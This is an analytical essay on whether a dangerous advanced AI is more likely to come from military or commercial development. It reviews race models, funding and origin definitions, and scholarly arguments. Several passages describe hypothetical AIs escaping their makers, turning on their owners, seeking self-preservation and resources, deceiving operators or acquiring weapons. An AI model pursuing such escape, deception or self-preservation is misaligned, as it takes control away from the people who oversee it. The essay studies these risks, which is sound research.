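# Military or Commercial Origins of Dangerous Advanced AI

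## What the question asks and how it can be answered

The question for forecasters is where an artificial intelligence (AI) system will have come from if it one day causes or nearly causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means deaths on a mass scale or comparable damage to whole societies. The two most discussed answers are weapons and defence programmes, and the companies, universities and non-profit laboratories that develop AI for markets, research or public use.

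The military answer is more familiar, in large part because of two American films. *WarGames* (1983) features WOPR, a military supercomputer that runs simulations of nuclear war, and *The Terminator* (1984) features Skynet, a defence network that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. The scholarly arguments for this answer don't depend on a machine becoming self-aware. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, argued that the most dangerous AI, and the hardest to defend against, is the kind that people make harmful on purpose, and he named robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons as the main examples. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argued that an AI whose owners want it to gain power over the outside world would succeed sooner than one that rebels early, because the first has its owners' help while the second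 must escape its makers and improve itself at the same time. They thought such owners were most likely to be military.

People who expect a commercial origin point to where the money, engineers and users are. Patrick Sullivan, in the War Room essay *A.I. & the Art of (Machine) War*, written around 2017 while he was a lieutenant colonel studying at the US Army War College, expected superintelligent AI to appear first in a commercial product. He argued that private firms invest on a scale governments cannot match, that ideas move freely between firms, and that their products improve as millions of people use them. He added that the product would not need a hostile purpose, borrowing Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking robot that would cover the world with strawberry fields in pursuit of its task. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, did not choose between military and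 commercial origins. He looked at where the money goes and concluded that the first general-purpose AI would more likely be a descendant of "a military machine or of an advertising algorithm" than of humanitarian software.

Some of these writers are answering different questions. Yampolskiy ranked kinds of AI by how much harm they could do, while Sullivan predicted who would build the most advanced system first, so they could both be right. Weighing the evidence for either answer first requires defining "dangerous", "origin" and a few terms for the systems themselves.

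A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, though definitions vary, and forecasts vary with them. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the US federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general, although some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. General-purpose AI is clearly dual-use, which causes much of the difficulty discussed below.

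### Three meanings of "dangerous"

A system may be dangerous because of what it can do. A model that could design a pathogen or disable a power grid is capable of mass harm even when no one is using it. In this sense, dangerous AI is most likely to come from whoever builds the most capable systems, whatever the systems are for. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, which might give one state a monopoly of strategic power. A company that reached superintelligence while building an office assistant would therefore have a militarily important system, even if it had never run a weapons project.

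The likeliest origin of loss of control, by contrast, is open to dispute. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists it among the hazards of military AI, alongside accidental use, as armed forces pass more command functions to software. Turchin and Denkenberger offered a mechanism, by analogy with the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, which high-speed computerised trading helped to cause. Two opposing military systems might remain in balance for a long time and then, within minutes or even milliseconds, tip into escalating attacks. Sullivan's strawberry robot is the civilian counterpart. It has a goal that nobody set limits on, though no enemy or weapons, and it becomes dangerous once it is capable enough to pursue that goal against resistance.

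Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, and the system's most likely origin depends on who those people are. Criminals and terrorists take what they can buy, download or steal, so they are more likely to use commercial or openly published models. A government preparing an attack is more likely to turn to its own forces and their contractors. The category is harder to apply in war, because an army that kills on a mass scale with an AI system working exactly as ordered fits the definition of misuse, but its government would not call it that. Yampolskiy recognised this problem and thought that distinguishing a "malevolent AI" from a merely more effective weapon was an important task for safety research.

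The origin also depends on how capable a system must be to cause a catastrophe. MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises an argument by Dubber and Lazar (2025) that the most urgent military threat comes from cyber agents, which plan and carry out whole cyber operations on their own and need not be superintelligent. Unlike a missile, such an agent can copy itself, spread its computation over many machines and keep redundant copies of its data. If they are right, defence systems well behind the frontier could also cause a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario that requires far more capability, in which a system discovers fundamental improvements to its own algorithms, becomes superintelligent within weeks, and can then attack infrastructure and release several biological weapons within hours. If catastrophe requires a leap of that kind, only the origin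 of the system that makes the leap matters, and the candidates are limited to the few developers at the frontier. This scenario is more speculative than the cyber argument, which rests on known properties of software, because its timetable of weeks is conjecture about a system that nobody has built.

### Four roles in a system's origin

"Where does it come from?" has more than one answer for most AI systems, because different bodies may fund a system, build it, deploy it and set its goals. In the first Terminator film, for example, a company called Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet for the commands that run America's strategic bombers and air defence. A military programme is development that a defence or intelligence body funds and directs for its own purposes, whether in-house or by contract, so Skynet counts as military even though a company builds it.

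A harder case is a company's general-purpose model running inside a military targeting system. The company raised the money and trained the model, mostly for other customers, and the armed forces deploy it. The model's goals come from both, because training gives it general dispositions, including what it will refuse to do, and the operator gives it specific tasks. Anthropic's Claude was in roughly this position. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* recounts that Claude was used inside Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, until autumn 2026, while the company and the Pentagon fought over who could set its limits.

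Asking when the danger entered a system gives a more useful answer than asking who made the system. Yampolskiy's taxonomy sorts dangerous systems by whether the danger entered before or after deployment, and by whether its cause was a deliberate act, a mistake, the system's environment or the system's changes to itself. Suppose a military targeting system contains a commercial model. If a flaw the model acquired in training causes a disaster, the danger has a commercial origin, and every civilian copy of the model has the same flaw. If the disaster results from an unlawful order, or from a decision to connect the model to weapons without a human check, the danger has a military origin, even though no military laboratory wrote any of the model's code. Real accidents will often involve both origins, and an investigator may struggle to separate them.

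When a defence agency pays for a university project, who directs the work is a better test of the system's origin than who funds it. A grant for open research on computer vision supports civilian development, since the researchers choose the methods and perhaps publish them, and the agency may never deploy anything. If the agency instead contracts the university to build a working target-recognition system, and specifies the product and its purpose, the project is a military programme carried out on a campus. If funding alone settled origin, much of AI's history would count as military, because, as Scaruffi notes, most investment in the field traditionally came, directly or indirectly, from bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Yampolskiy relied on a similar premise in 2015. He wrote, without citing a source, that militaries funded a majority of AI researchers, and he found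 it unsurprising that purposefully dangerous AI mainly took the form of weapons.

Some systems are hard to classify as either military or commercial in origin. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, US officials described early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models", a phrase that suggests general-purpose models adapted for military use. Origin can also change during development. Turchin and Denkenberger expected that government agencies might seize civil research once its military advantage became clear, and they cited the start of the Manhattan Project as the precedent. A system developed this way would begin as a commercial project and become a military one, so it could be counted as either.

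### A formula for weighing the evidence

With these definitions in place, the question reduces to two quantities. The military share, q, is the fraction of systems capable of catastrophic harm that come from military programmes. The hazard ratio, r, is how many times likelier a military system is to cause catastrophe than an equally capable civilian one. Then:

**P(military origin, given catastrophe) = qr / (qr + 1 − q)**

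The left-hand side is the probability that, given a catastrophe, the system that caused it had a military origin. The formula applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new information. If any one civilian system has probability h of causing a catastrophe, a military system has probability rh. For a system drawn at random from all dangerous systems in existence, the probability that it is military and causes a catastrophe is q × rh, and the probability that it is civilian and causes one is (1 − q) × h. The left-hand side is the first of these divided by their sum. The h cancels, so people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree about how likely one would be to have a military origin.

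For illustration only, let q = 0.05 and r = 5. Among 1,000 systems capable of catastrophic harm, 50 would be military and 950 civilian, and each military system would be five times as hazardous as each civilian one. The numerator is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 and the denominator is 0.25 + 0.95 = 1.20, so military systems would cause about 21% of catastrophes. That is far more than their 5% share of systems, but a civilian origin would still be much more likely. A military origin becomes more likely only when qr exceeds 1 − q, that is, when r exceeds (1 − q)/q, which is 19 when q is 0.05. Someone who believes that defence programmes are reckless can therefore still expect the catastrophe to be commercial if they also believe that most dangerous systems are commercial.

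Budgets, the supply of chips and staff, and counts of who builds frontier models bear mainly on q. Secrecy is the main source of error in this evidence. Turchin and Denkenberger, who favoured the military answer, conceded that the AI race of their day was mainly between commercial firms and universities, but added that public knowledge of clandestine military projects lags by many years. A count of known systems may therefore understate q, and nobody outside those programmes can tell by how much.

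Weapons, secrecy and pressure to act faster than an enemy all tend to raise r, but r could also be below 1. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports that some experts thought an American military project would be relatively safe because the US military faces strong moral constraints, has experience in handling security, and is very reluctant to develop technologies that may backfire, such as biological weapons. These reasons concern only the US military, and r could be quite different for another country's armed forces.

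An arms race affects both quantities, since it draws states into building advanced systems and rewards those who skip precautions. Opinion surveys are even harder to assign to one quantity or the other, because a respondent who names the military as the most likely source of harmful AI may believe either that it will build many advanced systems or that it will handle a few of them badly.

The values of q and r depend on which of the three senses of danger is used and on the capability threshold. If fairly modest cyber agents can cause a catastrophe, more defence systems are counted and q rises.

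Mixed systems are the hardest case for this calculation. Suppose, again for illustration, that 5% of dangerous systems come from military programmes in the strict sense and another 20% are company models in military service. Counting that 20% as civilian leaves q at 0.05, and with r at 5 the answer stays at about 21%. Counting it as military raises q to 0.25, and the same r now gives about 63%. The two results differ only because the same systems are classified differently. In practice r would change too, because a company's model under military orders may be less hazardous than a purpose-built weapon. It is cleaner to treat mixed systems as a third category with its own share and its own hazard.

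The answer matters for policy because different policy tools apply to different bodies. Licensing and compulsory testing can bind companies, but a government may exempt its own armed forces. Treaties bind states, which then have to impose the terms on firms. Inspectors need to know whether to ask for a company's training records or for entry to a secret site. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Yampolskiy cites, seeks to prohibit weapons that select and fire on targets without human approval. Such a ban would cover an autonomous targeting system but not the same underlying model running a bank's software. Sullivan expected a commercial origin. He doubted that the US government could suppress the basic technologies or steer private research away from superintelligence, and he wanted national strategy to include hedges against an uncontrolled, hostile AI that emerged anyway.

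## Theoretical arguments for a military and for a commercial origin

Much of the theoretical writing dates from 2013 to 2018, before companies released the general-purpose models now in wide use. Writers then had no advanced systems to examine, so they reasoned from incentives, asking who would want a dangerous AI, who could afford to build one, and who would skip precautions. Some of their premises bear on the share of dangerous systems that are military (q), and others on the extra hazard of a military system (r).

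### Danger by design

Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy sorts dangerous systems into eight categories, based on four causes and two stages, before and after deployment. A cyber weapon is made dangerous on purpose before deployment. A medical system is made dangerous on purpose after deployment if an intruder flips one sign in the function it maximises, so that it tries to cause cancer instead of curing it. Software bugs and badly chosen goals count as mistakes. Environmental causes include a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware. The last cause is self-modification, in which systems rewrite themselves until their built-in rules no longer bind them.

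He ranked deliberate design as the worst cause because it can include all the others. A designer who wants a harmful system can give it bad goals, weak safeguards and unstable self-modification all at once, while an accident might cause only one of these. He also thought that deliberate malice answered a common criticism of AI safety research, that the supposed dangers are side effects of particular designs and may never appear in practice. The criticism doesn't apply to a system whose builder intends the harm.

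This ranking concerns how bad an outcome could be, so it supports a military origin only with a further premise. Yampolskiy relied on his unsourced claim that militaries funded most AI researchers, but others writing at about the same time described the field differently. Patrick Sullivan's War Room essay quotes a report in which President Obama's Committee on Technology expected the private sector to be "the main engine of progress on AI". Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that armed forces had historically put little money into fundamental science, although they thought DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, had since filled the gap. Without the funding premise, the argument rests only on the fact that weapon makers intend to harm someone, which is little evidence of what share of dangerous systems they will build.

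Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, considered a wider range of actors, listing eleven kinds that might build a malevolent AI on purpose. The list begins with armed forces seeking dominance, governments that want hegemony or control over people, and corporations willing to break the law for a monopoly. The rest are would-be world rulers, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people who want to die by AI, psychopaths, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky and so ignore caution, and unethical safety researchers who want to protect their own funding. Pistono and Yampolskiy called the list far from comprehensive and gave no probabilities.

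Counting entries on such a list proves nothing, since a defence ministry has far more money than a cult. But most of the eleven actors could not train an advanced system themselves and would have to take someone else's. A deliberate catastrophe could therefore begin with a model that a company had meant for ordinary use. Yampolskiy had allowed for this a year earlier when he predicted "just add goals" software, an off-the-shelf intelligent system that any buyer could give a purpose.

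A weapon also differs from the system Yampolskiy feared most, which is designed to be as hostile as possible. A commander wants a weapon that obeys orders and spares his own side, so a machine that kills indiscriminately would be a military failure. Yampolskiy would probably reply by pointing to the human operator. Military drones of the time needed a person's approval to kill, but he considered this a logistical limit, not a technical one, and thought that armed forces could remove it whenever they liked. If so, the danger is that an obedient system will make an error when nobody is there to check it, which his taxonomy classifies as a mistake rather than malice.

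### The advantage of willing owners

Turchin and Denkenberger offered a more complete argument, because they tried to explain why a military project would win. Their first premise is that an AI with its owners' help improves faster than one that has to escape them, partly because escape and self-improvement interfere with each other. An escaping program benefits from being small, agile and alert to the outside world, but rewriting itself makes it larger and occupies it with its own workings for long periods. An escaped AI also has more enemies, and if its self-improvement stalls, it has no engineers to restart the process.

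This premise is not specific to the armed forces. A company that gives its model more chips, a staff of engineers and permission to work on its successor provides the same help. The AI also doesn't have to be loyal to receive this help. Turchin and Denkenberger accepted that the AI might turn on its owners after they had taken over the world together, so a project with willing owners can also end in loss of control.

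Their second premise is that help matters most when owners want power over the outside world rather than answers to "exotic math problems", and that such owners would most likely be "military or military-oriented". The term "military-oriented" is loose enough to cover many companies, and a firm that wants to dominate its market also directs its AI at the outside world. States may also seek power through means other than weapons. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) contends that non-military uses of AI may give countries larger advantages in the long term, because higher productivity compounds into economic growth. A government persuaded by this argument would pursue dominance by backing its civilian industry. The paper also judged military spending on AI at the time to be far too small to be called an "arms race".

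Turchin and Denkenberger concluded from these two premises that competition selects for military projects. If many teams start at the same time, and those with willing and ambitious owners move fastest, one of those teams will build the first superintelligence even if they are a small minority. The effect is strongest in a close race. They imagined a thousand teams with success dates scattered at random over one year, which would put about eight hours between the first success and the second, so a slight advantage would decide the race. But they admitted that most of the thousand or so real teams were working on narrow AI, systems for a limited kind of task. If there were only a handful of contenders, months apart, the leader's head start could easily outweigh the enthusiasm of a rival's owners. Selection also can't favour a military project unless one is already competing.

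By their own account, few were. They quoted a character in a 1959 novel by Stanislaw Lem who predicts that each superpower will build an ever larger strategic computer, and that parliaments will lose their say because any delay over money would give the enemy the lead. They wrote that the real race had not taken this form. The collapse of planned economies had removed one reason for governments to want AI, and long periods of low interest in the field, known as "AI winters", had made it look useless. The commercial sector had become the most innovative.

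The argument therefore depends on the state seizures of civilian research that Turchin and Denkenberger expected. They thought armed forces were good at exploiting promising work, as in the 1940s, when concentrated effort and generous funding rapidly accelerated nuclear, rocket and computer technology. If they are right, a military programme could produce the first superintelligence without having led the field. But the military would take over a system whose design and training were mostly complete, and any flaw already in it would be civilian in origin.

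They also argued that military work distorts an AI's values, which bears on r, because an AI will tend to use tools that it already has and has tested. An AI built for war will be better at violence than at negotiation, so it will tend to choose violence. It may also never disarm, since it can always imagine another enemy. They compared it to the Soviet Union, which put enormous resources into its armed forces at the expense of the workers it claimed to serve. In their most extreme example, two AIs each have orders to kill everyone on the other's side. Together the AIs amount to one system with the goal of killing everybody. This reasoning holds only for orders to exterminate, and most wars have narrower aims. They conceded that the real world is more complex, but added that any weapon can cause collateral damage.

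Another part of their argument about values also applies to civilians. Suppose someone finds a method for controlling a powerful AI, and many groups could use it, but the method isn't fully reliable. Cautious groups will wait. The first to go ahead will probably be unusually fond of risk and power, perhaps overconfident after earlier successes, and their AI will pursue their aims. Such a person could be the founder of a technology company as easily as a general.

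### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams racing to create the first AI and identifies the conditions under which the winner will have been careless. Readers can then ask whether military or commercial rivals are more likely to meet those conditions.

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, differences in capability are much bigger than anything a team can gain by reducing safety.

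A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can benefit by changing its own choice alone.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because its expected value is s if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival does. The gain is therefore εse/µ. On the other side, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those victories are now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/n. At equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

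**se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)**

The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), falling to zero once µ reaches en.

If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. If every team's capability is public, only the distance between the top two matters. The leader can afford precautions up to the point where the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake, so a lead of Δ gives s = Δ/e, again up to 1. Setting µ to 1 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these probabilities of disaster:

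| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does more weight on skill. Extra teams raise the risk throughout the table, except at higher values of µ when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The effect of information was unexpected. Complete ignorance is the safest state in every column. Whether private or public knowledge is safer varies. Public knowledge is safer in the table at an enmity of 0.5, but when µ is 2 and two teams have full enmity, the risk is 33% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge.

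The enmity term does not distinguish military from commercial rivalry. Every team has the same e towards every other, and Armstrong and colleagues mentioned unequal enmities only as a possible refinement. They also left out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Hostile states plausibly have a higher e than competing companies, because a firm that loses may still license the winner's product, while a government may expect to lose its independence. All else equal, that would make military races more dangerous and put r above 1.

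But military and commercial races would probably differ in more than hostility. Fewer states than companies might be able to enter such a race, and states hide their progress while companies advertise theirs. With µ at 1, the model gives a 67% risk of disaster both for two bitterly hostile states (e = 1) that each know only their own capability and for five moderately hostile companies (e = 0.5) whose capabilities are public. These inputs are guesses, and other plausible guesses would make either kind of race riskier than the other, so the model does not generally support the view that military races are more dangerous.

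It also treats a race as a contest among similar teams, but real rivalries overlap. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on international cooperation over AI, distinguishes two ways in which competition undermines safety. In a regulatory race to the bottom, countries neglect AI safety to help their companies thrive, which could lead to an unrestrained push for AGI. In a security dilemma, countries build AI weapons because their enemies do. The two need different solutions, since the article holds that only global agreements are useful against an arms race in which a single defector gives everyone else a reason to follow. But hostility between states can worsen both. A government that fears a foreign rival may relax the rules for its own companies, and any resulting disaster would have a commercial origin but partly military causes.

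A participant in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, doubted its assumption that safety always slows a team down, because a team may need some safety to build a system that works in the real world at all. The participant also proposed adding a government regulator to the model. This would probably distinguish the two origins better than enmity does, since companies might be regulated while armed forces were exempt.

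Beliefs about the race could matter as much as the race itself. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, introduced a *Foreign Affairs* article by warning that the perception of a race will push every country to deploy unsafe systems (CNAS, 2019). In the model, teams react to their true chances of winning, but a real government might abandon precautions to beat a rival that was years behind or not competing.

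### Whether armed forces can control what they build

Some of the risks that Turchin and Denkenberger described require neither a race nor a superintelligence. They expected an advanced military AI to plan strategy, direct forces, run nuclear warning and retaliation, develop new weapons and conduct cyber attacks, and they thought failure in any of these roles could have global consequences. A planning system might advise commanders that they must strike first or lose forever. An early-warning system might raise a false alarm, as older ones have done, but one that people would find harder to recognise as a mistake. This is the most credible part of their case for a high r, because it assumes only that armed forces will give AI these jobs.

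Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, reached a similar conclusion from the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) he predicted that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" more than once. Armed forces pursue technological superiority because it deters attack, but it does not prevent accidents. Each advance also spreads to other countries, whose safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded, and every new system adds to the interactions that can go wrong. Danzig found no way to eliminate these risks or even to stop them growing. He thought keeping a person "in the loop" of a system's decisions had little and declining benefit. He recommended more planning for accidents, designs that fail less harmfully, and cooperation with opponents on measures such as shared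 controls and reporting.

Danzig's prediction weakens the earlier argument that American military discipline would make a defence project relatively safe. Even if the United States were careful, its inventions would reach less careful armed forces, and r has to cover all of them. But Danzig was not comparing armed forces with companies. He blamed the complexity, opacity, novelty and interactivity of new systems, which are equally typical of commercial AI.

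Scott Sullivan (2026) compared military and commercial AI in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*. (He is a law professor at West Point, not to be confused with Patrick Sullivan.) He argued that a company whose AI fails usually loses customers or gets sued, while the harm from a military failure falls on taxpayers and on civilians near the fighting. He cited a Ukrainian programme that lets foreign arms manufacturers test their products in combat. The manufacturers get performance data almost immediately, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences of any failure. Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. A judge will notice if a chatbot invents a legal citation, but outside critics may never learn of a classified system's faults. He also quoted the Pentagon's AI strategy, which instructs officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

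That instruction is direct evidence of a willingness to trade safety for speed, which makes r above 1 more plausible. The contrast over costs is less convincing for catastrophes. Liability restrains firms in ordinary business, where a company can compensate a few thousand customers. But it would cover only a small part of the damage from a pandemic or a ruined power grid, because a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. Most of Sullivan's evidence concerns how fast armed forces adopt AI, and some of the AI he discusses comes from commercial laboratories.

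### Why the first such system might be a product

Patrick Sullivan argued for a commercial origin as one step in a longer argument. He held that superintelligence is realistic, that nobody will manage to limit it, that it will emerge outside the defence industry, that its developers' interests will differ from those of the United States, and that it will threaten human survival. He gave three reasons for expecting it to emerge outside the defence industry.

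Sullivan's first argument is about scale. He assumed that the US government had substantial classified AI projects, but expected combined private capabilities to dwarf them. His examples were IBM, whose computers had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which expected machine learning to change how it made all its services. A state could still buy or seize AI it had not built, as Turchin and Denkenberger expected, but Sullivan thought this unlikely in America. The largest technology companies operate and hold assets around the world and answer to shareholders, and he expected them to become more independent of the government as their power grew. The scale of private AI does not by itself establish this political forecast.

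He also thought that the private sector combined talent in ways governments could not copy. American software entrepreneurs can take ideas from one company to another, and investors will pay them to do it. People in a classified programme can't publish their work or take it to a competitor. However, a military laboratory can read the published research, add its own secret work and share nothing in return, which would keep it close behind the leaders at much lower cost. The free movement of ideas is therefore a better reason to expect companies to advance quickly than to expect armed forces to fall far behind. Under the race model, it may also make the commercial race more dangerous, because each team learns more about its rivals.

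His last reason was that AI improves with use. Enormous numbers of people constantly used products from Google, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, and each use could supply data for the next version. This argument is more persuasive for some abilities than for others, since billions of searches make a better search engine but don't obviously make a better strategist or chemist. Armed forces can also learn from use, as the Ukrainian testing programme shows, but only during a war.

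Lindsay made the rarity of war part of a broader argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He described current AI as a way of making predictions cheaply, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as the next word of a text or the object in a photograph. These predictions are useful only alongside good data and human judgement about what to aim for. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and bills because it has standard maps, records of millions of trips and an agreed goal, but it still relies on the driver to handle crowded streets. Stable institutions make such data and agreement possible. War breaks out where those institutions are weakest, between opponents who deceive one another and are willing to kill over their disagreements.

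Lindsay tested the point by asking whether war meets eight conditions that favour automation, drawn from work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell.

| Condition that favours automation | Lindsay's view of war |
|---|---|
| Clear inputs lead to clear outputs | Rarely true, because hundreds of factors interact |
| Large data sets exist, or people can create them | Each war is largely unique, though exercises help with some tactical tasks |
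| Goals and feedback are clear | Goals are ambiguous and disputed, and they shift |
| The task needs no long reasoning or common sense | Most command decisions need both |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Commanders demand reasons, and courts martial may too |
| Users can tolerate errors | Often true, but much less so in nuclear operations or hostage rescues |
| The thing to be learned changes slowly | Each side keeps adapting to the other |
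| The task needs no physical skill | Fighting and field repairs are physical work |

Only the condition about tolerance of errors is met fairly well. The condition about slow change is awkward for enthusiasts, because if AI speeds up war, it makes war harder for AI to learn.

His historical example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he believed nobody could write trustworthy software for it. The programmers would have to guess the characteristics of enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack, and nobody could test the system realistically beforehand. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and Parnas recalled programmers travelling by helicopter to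 fix the computers on navy ships. A nuclear battle of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. He also reported that colleagues who knew the software was impossible wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research.

Lindsay acknowledged that military AI sometimes works. He pointed to armed drones and automated sensors, and to less glamorous uses in logistics, administration and intelligence, where problems are stable and organisations have settled procedures. But his argument implies that armed forces are poor places to develop advanced AI, which lowers q. A more recent ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, lends some support from inside the defence world. It discusses how the Pentagon's rigid, divided structure leads it to give AI and cyber operations too little weight.

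Part of the argument is out of date. Lindsay called AGI "still just science fiction" and assumed that each use of AI needs its own suitable data. But a general-purpose model can draft a plan or summarise intelligence without training on records of earlier wars. Scott Sullivan notes reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude when they began operations in Iran in 2026. This counts against the view that AI is poorly suited to war, but it is consistent with the view that AI comes from commercial development.

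AI that is poorly suited to war can still be dangerous. If war makes AI unreliable and armed forces deploy it anyway, they will build few advanced systems but have more accidents with the ones they use. Lindsay's argument would then lower q and raise r, and its overall effect on the most likely origin would depend on which changed more.

### General capability and AI that arms itself

Another argument for a commercial origin is that general ability makes an AI dangerous whether or not anyone trains it for war. Companies want models that can write software, plan long projects, persuade customers and help with biology, because people will pay for these skills. The same skills would let a system break into computers, deceive its operators or design a pathogen. For example, a model that finds security flaws for a bank to repair has also found flaws that an attacker could exploit. On this view,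 weapons training adds little to the danger of a sufficiently capable system, and the most dangerous developer is the one with the most advanced AI.

Turchin and Denkenberger made a version of this argument in the same chapter that predicted a military origin. They built on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's claim that very different AIs will develop some of the same intermediate goals, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. An AI whose goals have no limit in space or time would also need to overcome anyone who might stop it, possibly including its makers, national governments, other development teams and other AIs. It would therefore seek the means to kill or coerce them, whatever its original purpose. Turchin and Denkenberger applied this even to a benevolent AI, which might sacrifice some lives if it calculated that victory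 would save more.

Other writers gave civilian examples. Yampolskiy warned that a system designed only to answer questions could become extremely dangerous if it tried to obtain more computing power regardless of the consequences. Patrick Sullivan imagined a machine that took a single interaction with one person as evidence that humanity threatened its survival.

If any sufficiently capable AI with such goals would arm itself, a military system is no more dangerous than a civilian one of equal ability, and r is close to 1. The formula from the previous section then reduces to about q. Someone who thinks that 5% of such systems will come from military programmes should put the chance of a military origin at about 5%.

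The weak point of this argument is the word "sufficiently". A civilian AI that wants weapons has to find them, break into the systems that control them and avoid discovery, and people can notice and stop it at each step. An AI that already controls weapons skips these steps. *Trust and Cooperation* goes further and argues that the threat comes from "super-power" instead of superintelligence. A system well below human intelligence could endanger humanity if people put it in charge of something powerful enough, such as nuclear weapons. For such systems r could be very large, because an equally limited AI in an office could do almost no comparable harm. The military case is therefore strongest for AI of modest ability with direct access to weapons, and it weakens as systems become able to obtain that access themselves.

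How much the modest systems matter depends on whether governments will give them such control. Governments have a good reason not to do so with nuclear weapons. Missile submarines can survive a first strike and respond later, so a state that has them gains little from a machine that can launch within seconds. Governments have a stronger incentive to hand over control of missile defence and cyber defence, because people may be too slow to respond in time.

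A commercial AI might also cause a war without controlling any weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger pointed out that other states could regard a self-improving AI as a cyber weapon even if a private company owned it. A country that was losing the race might attack the project's computers, chip factories or scientists while it still could, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The company's leaders might work in secret because they knew of this risk. Armed forces acting on human orders would do the killing in such a war, although a company's AI had provoked it.

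## Social networks and logistics firms as possible origins

Two accounts describe how civilian AI could do great harm without weapons or a hostile purpose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described social media software that changes its users to increase clicks. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described automated companies that trade with one another until nobody can steer or stop them. Researchers have tested parts of Russell's account on real users, while the evidence for Critch's is mostly indirect.

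### How a feed could change its users

A recommender system chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. The platform can't easily measure whether a post was worth someone's time, so it relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity meant to track what users want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) describes the proxies that Twitter used in April 2023. For each tweet, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering for at least two minutes.

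Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that software designed to maximise clicks can increase them in two ways. It can find items that users already like, as its designers expect. It can also change users' preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict, which makes it easier to choose items they will click on. Russell thought that people with extreme political views tended to be more predictable. If so, the software would get more clicks by making people more extreme, even though nobody had programmed it with a political aim.

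Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user clicks on 30% of moderate posts. If the feed switches to partisan posts, the user clicks on only 25% of the first 50, but then acquires a taste for them and clicks on 40% of the rest. Over 200 posts, the moderate feed gets 60 clicks and the partisan feed gets 72.5. Software trained to maximize total clicks will learn to show partisan posts, while software trained to maximize only the next click will keep showing moderate ones. Russell's mechanism is therefore most worrying in systems that learn from long-run results. Twitter used predictions of reactions to single tweets, which gives a weaker incentive to change users, although they may still change by accident as they get used to what they see.

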